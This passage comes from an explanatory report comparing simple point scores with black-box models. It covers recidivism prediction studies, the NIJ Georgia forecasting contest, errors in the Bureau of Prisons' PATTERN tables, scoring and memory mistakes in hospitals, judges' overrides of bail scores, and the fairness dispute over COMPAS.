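The card's average AUC in cross-validation was 0.697, and its printed risks differed from the observed rates by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The card is therefore well calibrated but only moderately good at ranking people by risk.

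### Nine methods on the same records

The card's data come from a US Department of Justice study that followed prisoners released in 15 states in 1994. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) used 33,796 of these prisoners to compare nine methods, including SLIM, which produced the yes/no rule. Criminologists already disagreed about whether machine learning predicted reoffending better than ordinary regression, and two teams had published opposite conclusions in 2013.

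Every method could use the same 48 yes/no facts, such as whether the prisoner was under 25, had broken prison rules or had a prior arrest for a drug offence. The list left out race. SLIM could put at most eight of them on a card, each worth from −10 to 10 points. The researchers fitted the models to two thirds of the prisoners and tested them on the rest. The table shows the AUCs for SLIM and four of the other methods, including a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

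| Arrest within three years for | Share arrested | SLIM | Ridge regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Drugs | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
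| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

For the first five outcomes, SLIM was within 0.02 of the best method. Ridge regression, which is also a weighted sum, was never more than 0.02 behind boosted trees and beat them on sexual violence. Interactions between these 48 facts evidently add little accuracy, so most of SLIM's small loss probably comes from using only a few of the facts.

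The gap of 0.08 for murder and manslaughter is much larger, but it is based on only about 80 arrests in the test group, so chance could account for much of it. SLIM may also have assigned points poorly, because the group used to build the cards contained only about 160 such arrests.

The random forest's poor results for rare crimes probably have a different cause, which is how Zeng and colleagues calculated AUC. For each method, they built 19 yes/no models that weighted missed cases and false alarms differently, then drew a curve through the results. A method that predicts "no arrest" for everybody at nearly every weighting gets an AUC of about 0.5. A random forest can usually rank people by predicted probability even when it puts nobody above 50%, so calculating the AUC from that ranking would probably have given a higher figure.

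As in the sleep apnoea study, SLIM's AUCs come from many cards, in this case 19 for each outcome. The RiskSLIM card's AUC of 0.697 is a better guide to the accuracy a court would get from a single card. It is about 0.03 below the 0.73 for boosted trees, although the two figures come from slightly different tests.

Turning every fact into a yes/no answer could have made the black-box models less accurate, since they can use exact ages and numbers of arrests. When the researchers restored the exact values, most results changed little, but the support vector machine improved by 7.7% on murder and manslaughter. Grouping measurements into bands therefore seems to lose little accuracy for common crimes and perhaps more for the rarest ones.

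Some other readable models did much worse than SLIM. CART, a method from 1984 that grows a single decision tree, had an AUC of 0.68 for any arrest and 0.59 or less for every other outcome. Rudin and Ustun suspect that results like these are why many people expect readable models to be inaccurate. A company that compared its black box only with CART could claim a large advantage, most of which would disappear in a comparison with a better simple model.

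A model with an AUC just above 0.7 still makes many mistakes. Out of 1,000 people leaving prison, about 590 are arrested within three years. The five-line yes/no rule flags 452 of them, along with 182 of the 410 who are not arrested. Out of 10,000 people, SLIM's six-line card for murder and manslaughter flags about 39 of the 70 who are arrested for one of these crimes and about 3,500 who are not, so its positive predictive value is about 1%. A black-box model with an AUC of 0.70 would do better, but nearly all its flags would still be false alarms.

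### COMPAS against two facts and untrained people

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two factors predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, the secret tool in the Rodríguez and Loomis cases, which uses 137. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the two factors as age and number of prior convictions. The RiskSLIM card relies mostly on nearly the same two facts.

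The figure of 137 overstates the contrast. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS collects many facts about a person's circumstances but uses relatively few of them in its risk score. The comparison also doesn't test machine learning, because COMPAS is probably not a complex model by Rudin's account. It does suggest that a court could replace the COMPAS risk score with a sum that defendants can check, with almost no loss of accuracy.

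Dressel and Farid's better-known comparison was between COMPAS and 400 people recruited online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. About 48% of these defendants did reoffend, so always answering "no" would have been right 52% of the time.

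Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom had long worked on risk assessment, objected that the experiment made the task too easy. Participants saw only facts that predict reoffending, whereas a judge must also read a lot of information that doesn't. They learned after every answer whether they were right, and they could earn a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy. COMPAS still beat them by a small but statistically significant margin.

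In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants. They first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression that used the same few facts. The regression may have beaten COMPAS partly because the researchers fitted it to other defendants from Broward County.

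People did much worse when the event was rare. Only 11% of the Broward defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, and the researchers repeatedly told the participants so. Without feedback, the participants predicted far too many arrests and were right only 60% of the time. Feedback raised their accuracy to 83%. COMPAS and the regression both reached 89%, but a rule that predicted no violent arrests would have done the same, so this accuracy doesn't show that either could identify the defendants who would be arrested for a violent crime.

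Rankings show the difference between people and formulas more clearly. In two other groups, the researchers could add ten facts about each person, including employment, education and drug use. One group contained 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom returned to prison or jail. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned, only slightly more than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The half that the LSI-R, an established risk tool, ranked riskiest included 74%, and the half that a regression ranked riskiest included 80%.

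With only the basic facts, people ranked offenders about as well as the regression did. The ten extra facts improved the regression's rankings but hardly changed people's. This fits Dawes's view that people are bad at combining facts, even when someone has chosen relevant ones for them. Judges seldom learn what happens to the people they release, so the experiments without feedback are closer to their situation. However, Lin and colleagues did not test judges, and none of their formulas was a complex machine-learning model.

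### Florida, Kentucky and moving between them

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) later tested RiskSLIM itself against black-box models, using records of people recently charged with a crime instead of people leaving prison. The records covered 1,954 people from Broward County and 250,778 from Kentucky. The models predicted six kinds of new charge, including violent, drug and property crimes, over six months and over two years, which made twelve tasks in each place.

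The readable models were CART, RiskSLIM and two additive models. One additive model fits a curve to each factor and includes a few interactions, while the other divides up to 15 factors into many small steps. In Broward, the AUCs of the best readable model and the best other model differed by 0.002 to 0.026. In Kentucky, the tree-based program XGBoost came first on all twelve tasks, but it led the best readable model by only 0.004 to 0.015.

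The Kentucky result is especially useful because the dataset is large. As in medicine, a simple model that matches a complex one on a small dataset may fall behind as the data grow. A quarter of a million records should be enough to find any strong interactions among the 40 or so facts in this dataset, yet XGBoost still gained very little accuracy.

But the readable models that came so close to XGBoost were not point scores. In Kentucky, RiskSLIM did worse than CART and both additive models. In predicting any new conviction within two years, it also scored 0.003 below the Public Safety Assessment, a published seven-factor point score used by many American courts. Rudin helped to develop RiskSLIM and co-wrote this study, so carelessness in running the model is unlikely to explain the poor result.

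The card that RiskSLIM produced for that task lost accuracy because it uses only the number of prior arrests and ignores age. It gives one point for at least two arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. The four possible totals correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Even so, the card nearly matched a seven-factor national score. The additive model with steps used 14 factors for the same task, so a point score with ten or fifteen lines might have recovered much of the difference.

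RiskSLIM's card for Broward is quite different from the Kentucky card. It gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanour charges and having any charge in the past three years. For a 50-year-old man with five arrests that led to convictions, all for felonies and all more than three years ago, the Kentucky card gives a 73% risk of a new conviction within two years. The Broward card gives him a 12% risk of a new charge, even though charges are more common than convictions.

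Wang and colleagues tested how well models built in one place predicted any new charge within two years in another. When used in Broward, black boxes and long regressions built in Kentucky had AUCs 0.035 to 0.060 lower than those built in Broward, and the loss was similar for readable models. When models built in Broward were used in Kentucky, the loss was 0.051 to 0.086 for black boxes and long regressions and 0.046 to 0.120 for readable models.

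Using a model built in a different place reduced accuracy several times more than using the best readable model instead of XGBoost did. Simple models did not clearly protect against this loss, or against changed event rates in Ebrahim's medical tests.

Some of the loss comes from differences in the data rather than real differences between the two places. In Kentucky, the researchers counted only charges that led to a conviction, while in Broward they counted every charge because too few records would otherwise have remained. A model built in one place and tested in the other therefore had to predict a somewhat different outcome from different inputs. The Broward models were also trained on less than one hundredth as many people as the Kentucky models. But the places also differed in the ages at which people reoffended. Reoffending was most common between 18 and 29 in Broward and in the early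 to mid-thirties in Kentucky, so a point score that adds points for youth would suit Broward better.

Many American courts use the same tool for years without refitting it. The Public Safety Assessment is based on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, which may keep it from reflecting the peculiarities of any one place, but it can't fit all of them. In Broward, the two additive models predicted better than both the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS on most tasks, probably partly because they were trained on local records.

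### The Georgia contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held an open contest to predict reoffending (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*). Teams received records of about 18,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. They had to forecast whether another 7,807 would be arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour in the first, second or third year after release. Anyone arrested in one year was left out of the next year's forecast.

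The NIJ measured accuracy by the Brier score, for which lower is better. The table shows the scores for men. The demographic table assigns each man the average arrest rate for people of his age, race and sex, or some combination of these. The small teams had up to ten members, and the overall winners in each year were larger businesses.

| Forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (50% for everyone) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
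| Same average risk for everyone | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.164 |
| Best demographic table | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Fourth-placed small team | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.153 |
| Top team | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |

The coin flip is a very easy standard to beat, since only 31% of the men were arrested in the first year. Giving everyone the average risk is a fairer standard. The best of the 57 entries had an error just 12% lower than that, and it left most of the variation between people unexplained.

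The gaps can be converted to percentage points, which are easier to judge, because an error in a predicted risk adds its square to the expected Brier score (see the fifth section). If the top team's first-year forecasts had been the men's true risks, the fourth-placed small team's forecasts would typically have been off by about 5 percentage points, and the demographic table's by about 14. An error of 5 points would seldom change a parolee's level of supervision, but an error of 14 points often could. The results for women were similar, with first-year scores of 0.190 for the best demographic table, 0.174 for the fourth-placed small team and 0.172 for the top team.

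The exception was men in the second year, for whom the top team scored 0.154 and the fourth-placed small team 0.169, a relative difference of 8.5%. One possible reason is that the second-year data included new facts about supervision, such as how often officers filed reports of misconduct. These were averages over the whole three years, so a forecast for year two could draw on events from years two and three, which a parole officer could not have known in advance. The top team may have made better use of this information than the small team did, in which case part of its lead would disappear in practice.

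In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, NIJ researchers White, Rief and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 reports by prize-winning teams and concluded that there was no practical difference between the teams' scores and no single best way to build a model. They say that winning scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place, but the top scores in the men's second-year results clearly differed by more. Prize winners were also bound to have similar scores because the contest selected them for being near the top.

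Seven of the teams added outside data, including census figures and measures of traffic and access to food. Most reported a gain too small to be useful in practice. To protect privacy, the NIJ had given only the broad area where each person lived, with at least 100,000 residents, so the teams could learn little from these data about anyone's own street.

Circo and Wheeler (2025), one of the successful teams, used XGBoost but report in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* that many other types of model performed very similarly. In a blog post about the contest, Wheeler suggests that a simple set of regression weights would probably not have won a prize but would have been accurate enough to use. He adds that 20,000 records is close to the dataset size at which regression and tree-based models perform about equally. These are an experienced competitor's expectations,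 and his post reports no test of a simple score.

The contest provides only indirect evidence about point scores because the published baselines did not include one. The demographic table is a poor substitute, since it leaves out criminal records, but it gives a rough limit on the loss. A point score that used only age, sex and race would score about 0.210 for men in the first year, and adding prior arrests should bring it closer to the top team's 0.190. The total loss, from both the simple form and any omitted facts, should therefore be less than 0.020. Circo and Wheeler have published the materials needed to repeat their work, so another researcher could measure the loss by fitting an optimised point score to the same data.

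### Why accuracy levels off

Very different methods reached similar accuracy in Georgia, in Kentucky and on the 1994 records. This suggests that the accuracy a model can reach depends mainly on the outcome being predicted and the available facts, not on the model's form. Zeng and colleagues say there may be no model that predicts arrests in their data substantially better.

Chance alone could keep the AUC this low. Suppose half of the people leaving prison have a true risk of arrest of 30%, the other half have a risk of 70%, and a model knows every person's risk exactly. The high-risk half would account for 70% of the people who are arrested, and the low-risk half for 70% of those who aren't. If we pair a random person who is arrested with a random person who isn't, the arrested person has the higher score 49% of the time, and the two tie 42% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUC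 is 0.70, and no model could do better. For a perfect model to reach 0.90 in this example, the two risks would have to be 10% and 90%.

Real risks probably vary more than the models can detect, because prison and court files leave out so much. The 1994 records contain nothing on employment history, family background or visits in prison, and almost nothing on education. Fewer than 14% of prisoners had a usable entry for drug treatment, so the researchers dropped it. Most of the 48 facts they kept describe a person's age or criminal record in slightly different ways. A black-box model can combine these facts in more complex ways than a point score can, but they contain little further information for it to use.

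Better records could therefore raise the limit, as the ten extra facts did for Lin and colleagues' regression. Better records might also help flexible models more than cards, for instance if losing a job raised the risk of reoffending much more for someone with a history of drug use. These studies don't show how often that happens, because most of them relied on criminal records and basic personal details.

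Arrest is also an imperfect measure of offending. Suppose half of the people released commit another crime, police arrest 60% of these reoffenders and nobody else, and a model correctly identifies who reoffends and who doesn't. Its AUC for predicting arrest would be only 0.86, because it would also give high scores to the reoffenders who weren't arrested.

A model can become better at predicting arrests without becoming better at predicting crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. A flexible model that uses people's addresses could learn this pattern and predict arrests more accurately than a point score that leaves addresses out. Wang and colleagues counted only convictions in their Kentucky data, partly to reduce this problem. But convictions miss even more crimes than arrests do, and they also depend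 on the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

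## Do practitioners check the scores they use?

Practitioners often add up scores wrongly, misremember short rules and miss bad predictions, even when they can see how a model works. In one large American city, most judges made worse decisions when they overrode a point score. Outsiders with time and data have found errors that a score's daily users had missed.

### Arithmetic on the wards

A nurse can recount a short score in seconds, but the first count is often wrong. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, rechecked 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. The ward used a paper chart similar to NEWS but with only five measurements. An alert was due if any measurement scored 3 points or the total reached 4.

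Staff had filled in every measurement and its points in 13,079 of these sets, and 16.9% of those contained a mistake in the points, the total or both. Many mistakes made no difference to the patient's care. But across all the sets, 1,554 should have led to an alert, and in a third of those (515), staff did not record a score high enough to trigger one. They also recorded 234 alerts that the measurements did not justify.

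Mistakes were most common when a patient first became unstable. Staff made mistakes in 3% of sets of measurements during a run of three or more totals of 0, but in 55% of the first sets after such a run. Zeros are easy to add, which explains part of the difference. Staff may also have expected another 0 because they could see the earlier totals on the chart. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an electronic chart could hide those totals until the nurse has entered the new measurements.

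Errors were also common in earlier studies that the researchers cite, with rates above 20% and, in one case, 36%. *AutoPEWS*, which describes a score for children in hospital, reports that chart audits at the hospital where it was developed often found totals that did not match the recorded measurements. At another hospital, according to *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, only 71% of hand-calculated scores were accurate. After the hospital added a calculator to its electronic records, a review of 998 charts found no errors, and the typical delay before staff recorded a score fell from 54 minutes to 20.

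A hospital can therefore prevent most adding mistakes by having a computer total the points, and staff can still read them. But software can be wrong too. *Validation of Computerized Automatic Calculation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* compared software and hand-calculated totals for SOFA, an intensive-care score that adds points for six organ systems. When the two totals differed by more than two points, the researchers checked the record organ by organ to find the cause, then adjusted the software. This was easier because SOFA is a sum, so they could trace a wrong total to a particular organ.

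### A prison score with the wrong points

The US Bureau of Prisons uses a 15-factor point score called PATTERN to estimate the risk that a federal prisoner will be arrested again within three years of release. Men and women each have two tables, one for any offence and one for violent offences, and a prisoner's category is the higher of the two results. The line between low and medium risk matters most, because it affects whether prisoners can use credits earned by completing programmes to leave prison early under supervision.

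In August 2020 the Department of Justice hired two outside consultants to retest the score. They found mistakes in three rows of the points tables published that January, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

| Table | Factor | Published points | Correct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, violent offences | Time since last serious infraction in prison | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
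| Women, any offence | Time since last serious infraction in prison | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Women, violent offences | Criminal history | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

The men's table for any offence also put the boundary between minimum and low risk at 11 points instead of the correct 9. The developers had used the correct values in their analysis, so the mistakes arose between the analysis and the tables that staff used.

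A man who had committed a serious infraction two months earlier should have received 3 points for it in the violent-offence table, but the published table gave him 6. If his correct total was 23, the extra 3 points moved him from the low-risk category, which ends at 24, to medium risk. The Bureau had to reassess 1,745 prisoners whose category changed under the corrected tables.

Publishing the points doesn't seem to have helped anyone notice the mistakes sooner. A prisoner who recounted his score from the published table would have got the same wrong total as the Bureau. The wrong rows also looked reasonable. In the men's violent-offence table, a recent serious infraction counted twice as much as a recent infraction of any kind, as a reader might expect. The correct rows in the men's table for any offence look stranger, because a recent serious infraction counts half as much as a recent infraction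 of any kind. The consultants found the mistakes by going through the developers' data, computer code and documents.

They also found errors in the code behind the regression, which nobody could have seen from the card. The code counted programmes that prisoners joined, although the card gives points for programmes they completed. It treated each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed programme. It also used each prisoner's age at release, whereas staff use the age at assessment.

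When the consultants corrected the code and refitted the regression, 37 of the 60 weights changed. A provisional version of the score with the new weights put 14,170 of the 130,669 prisoners in a different category, and 5,478 of them crossed the line between low and medium risk.

The score's accuracy hardly changed after the correction. The tables from January 2020 had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, and the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives 0.75 to 0.79 for the corrected version, on updated data. This fits the mathematics in the second section, where quite different weights ranked people in nearly the same order. So an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the errors, although they could change the category of about one prisoner in ten.

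### Remembering a five-item rule

Supporters of point scores often say people can memorise them. The Ottawa ankle rules, which help doctors decide whether an injured ankle or foot needs an X-ray, are a good test of this claim because they have only five items. Roughly, the doctor orders an X-ray if the patient can't walk four steps or has tenderness at any of four particular places on the bones. This is equivalent to a score with one point per item and a threshold of 1. The rules catch over 99% of fractures.

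Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004), in *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, surveyed Canadian emergency doctors and received 261 replies, a 69% response rate. All but one knew of the rules, and 90% said they used them always or most of the time when the rules applied. The researchers also asked the doctors to pick the rules' five items from a list that included five plausible wrong ones. Only 31% chose all the right items and none of the wrong ones.

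A doctor who adds an item to the rules will order some unnecessary X-rays, while one who forgets an item could miss a fracture. The 31% figure combines both kinds of mistake. Doctors can look the rules up instead of relying on memory, but many may see no reason to, since 89% of emergency doctors in a related 2005 paper called the rules easy to remember.

In *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023) reviewed 39 studies of rules for ankle, knee, neck and head injuries. Knowledge of the rules was generally poor. In one study of the Ottawa knee rules, only 2% of doctors answered all five questions correctly, but 79% got four right. In another study, senior doctors answered 59% of questions about a head-injury rule correctly and registered nurses 44%.

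Many doctors who use a rule also weigh other factors. In the Canadian survey, 42% said they based their decision mainly on the ankle rules, another 42% also considered a few other factors, and 15% said the rules were only one factor among many. Brehaut and colleagues suspect that some of the extra factors are inappropriate, since doctors could reasonably decide using the rules alone.

Reminders can make up for some of this. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging* describes a Boston study in which a reminder appeared in patients' electronic records. The notes were consistent with the ankle rules for 93% of patients with the reminder and 62% without it. The review calls this a randomised trial but also describes the groups as coming from different periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the difference.

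### Noticing a bad prediction

Users who add up a score correctly still have to recognise when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people do this. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York, in most cases with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each flat.

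The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that predicted a flat's price from either two facts or eight. Two of these groups saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other two saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two-fact and eight-fact models to give the same rounded prediction for almost every flat in the test, so any difference in behaviour among the first four groups came from how the model was presented.

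People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box rated theirs. But they did not follow the model any more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates of ordinary flats more accurate.

The last flat in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights again made larger errors than those who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

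A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave very similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

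Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the flat. They suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. A hospital could do all three with a point score.

The experiments tested whether participants noticed an unusual flat, so they are less relevant to whether practitioners notice an odd weight, as a doctor does when questioning a card that subtracts points for asthma. Doctors and judges might also look harder than the participants, who had no professional knowledge of property and would not hurt anyone by getting a price wrong.

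Doctors don't always notice bad predictions either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Most cases came with an AI model's predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

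Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without a model, and the table shows how much their accuracy changed with each kind of help.

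| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. They clearly did not restore accuracy to its level without a model.

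*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, using a model that wasn't deliberately biased. Their accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction. It rose only to 88.5% when they also saw a map of what the model had used, and this further increase could be due to chance.

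These medical experiments are evidence against post hoc explanations of black-box models. Supporters of point scores also distrust such explanations. A point score would have shown the bias openly, as points for being 80 or over. Clinicians might not have objected, though, because many sound medical scores give points for age.

None of these experiments compares practitioners using a point score with practitioners using a black-box model. A direct test would give two groups of doctors or judges the same cases, one group with a point score and the other with an equally accurate black-box model, and plant the same errors in both tools. If the group with the point score caught more of the errors without rejecting more good predictions, that would be strong evidence that point scores are easier to check.

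### When judges and clinicians override a score

Doctors and judges are usually free to ignore a score, and many do. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

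The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* describes research on Kentucky and Virginia, which had both adopted risk scores to reduce the number of people in jail and prison. Many judges there ignored the recommendations based on the scores. The research shows that a score can lose its influence, but it doesn't establish that the judges were wrong to depart from it, since they may have known something important that the score left out.

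Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether overrides improve decisions. They used bail records from a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The city scores each risk separately, with up to 73 points for missing court and up to 30 for a new arrest. Software converts each total to a category from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention.

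The judges see the categories instead of the totals. But they have the list of factors and training in how the points work, so they could calculate the totals themselves. The report they receive also contains facts that are not counted in the score, such as a description of the charges and any concerns about mental illness. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

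It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient judges released many people like those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those released people to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

The researchers could then compare each judge with the score at the same release rate. For example, for a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the judge had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores. A lenient judge therefore did not count as less accurate just for releasing more defendants.

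Compared with following the score at the same release rates, the judges' choices added an average of 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records, so their advantage seems to come from facts that the score leaves out. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

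These judges had the factors in front of them, and only a small minority adjusted well, which weakens the argument that a readable score lets a judge see what is missing and adjust for it. But judges might have made even worse overrides if they could not have seen which facts the score used, and the city had no black-box model for comparison.

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors have good reasons for departing from guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others on treatment for atrial fibrillation, the condition for which doctors use CHADS2 and its successors. It found that differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. Another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps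 because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

Some of the scoring mistakes on the Oxford ward may also have been informal overrides. When staff wrongly recorded an alert, the patient's next measurements warranted one 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score with no alert. When staff missed an alert, the next measurements did not warrant one 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correctly recorded alert. Clifton and colleagues think that nurses sensed changes in their patients before the measurements showed them, and suggest adding points for staff concern.

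At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Mistakes are most likely to change whether an alert is due when the true total is close to the threshold. A patient whose true total is 3 is also more likely to reach 4 at the next check than a patient whose true total is 0, whatever the nurse suspects. The comparison did not adjust for this. Still, nurses' judgment plausibly adds more than the bail judges' does, because a nurse can watch the patient and soon learns what happens, while the judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing.

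### Checks by auditors, lawyers and researchers

Defenders of point scores reply that people other than the user also need to check a score. An auditor or a defence lawyer can spend days on a card that a nurse has to use in a minute. In the flat-price experiments, for example, the researchers could see that the model gave too much weight to extra bathrooms, so they knew which flats would expose its mistakes. They say this would have been harder with a black-box model.

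Lawyers can also recalculate a client's PATTERN score without asking the Bureau of Prisons for anything, because the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) publishes the tool's score sheets and the cutoffs between categories. Glenn Rodríguez could not do this with his COMPAS score.

Readers can also check the tables against one another. In the corrected tables from 2021, the highest points for each factor add up to 113 for men and 102 for women for any offence, and to 71 for men for violent offences. These totals match the top of the printed ranges. For women and violent offences, the total is 43, but the printed range stops at 33. Simple addition is enough to find this error, which is harmless because any total of 26 or more counts as high risk.

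Outside criticism has also influenced PATTERN's design. The National Institute of Justice says discussions with outside experts and other interested groups have informed its work on how to define reoffending and which facts the score should use. People can make more specific objections when they can see the factors and points.

But the consultants found the most serious errors in PATTERN because they had the developers' data and code. With the same access, they could also have audited a black-box model and might have found the miscounted programmes just as easily.

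Outside checks can also be slow. The Bureau began using the faulty tables in January 2020, the consultants found the mistakes that autumn, and the deadline for reassessing the affected prisoners was the end of February 2021. The pandemic had stopped most prison programmes, so the National Institute of Justice believes nobody lost the chance to earn credits. But the Bureau was also using PATTERN to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic, and a prisoner in the wrong category could have waited a year for a correction.

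## Are simple scores fairer?

A point score lets anyone see whether race or sex earns points, and its maker can limit the gap between groups when choosing the points. But a score that leaves out race can still treat racial groups very differently, and a short one may omit facts that would have helped members of a disadvantaged group. A score's fairness depends more on its inputs and on how people measure fairness than on its simplicity.

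### What a reader can see on the card

*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes a scorecard that predicts whether a credit-card customer in Taiwan will default on the next payment. It adds 5 points for late payment in each of two recent months, 2 for each of three other factors and 2 for being a woman, and it predicts a default if the total is above 10. If a man was late in both months and has none of the other factors, he scores 10 and the card predicts that he won't default, but a woman with the same record scores 12, so it predicts that she will.

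Anyone who reads the card can object to that line. To find the same fault in a neural network, a tester would have to run the network twice on the same customer, changing only the sex. This test is easy but requires access to the model, which a customer may not have.

### The dispute over race in COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a medium or high rating meant much the same for both races, since about six in ten defendants of each race who received one went on to reoffend. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial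 bias.

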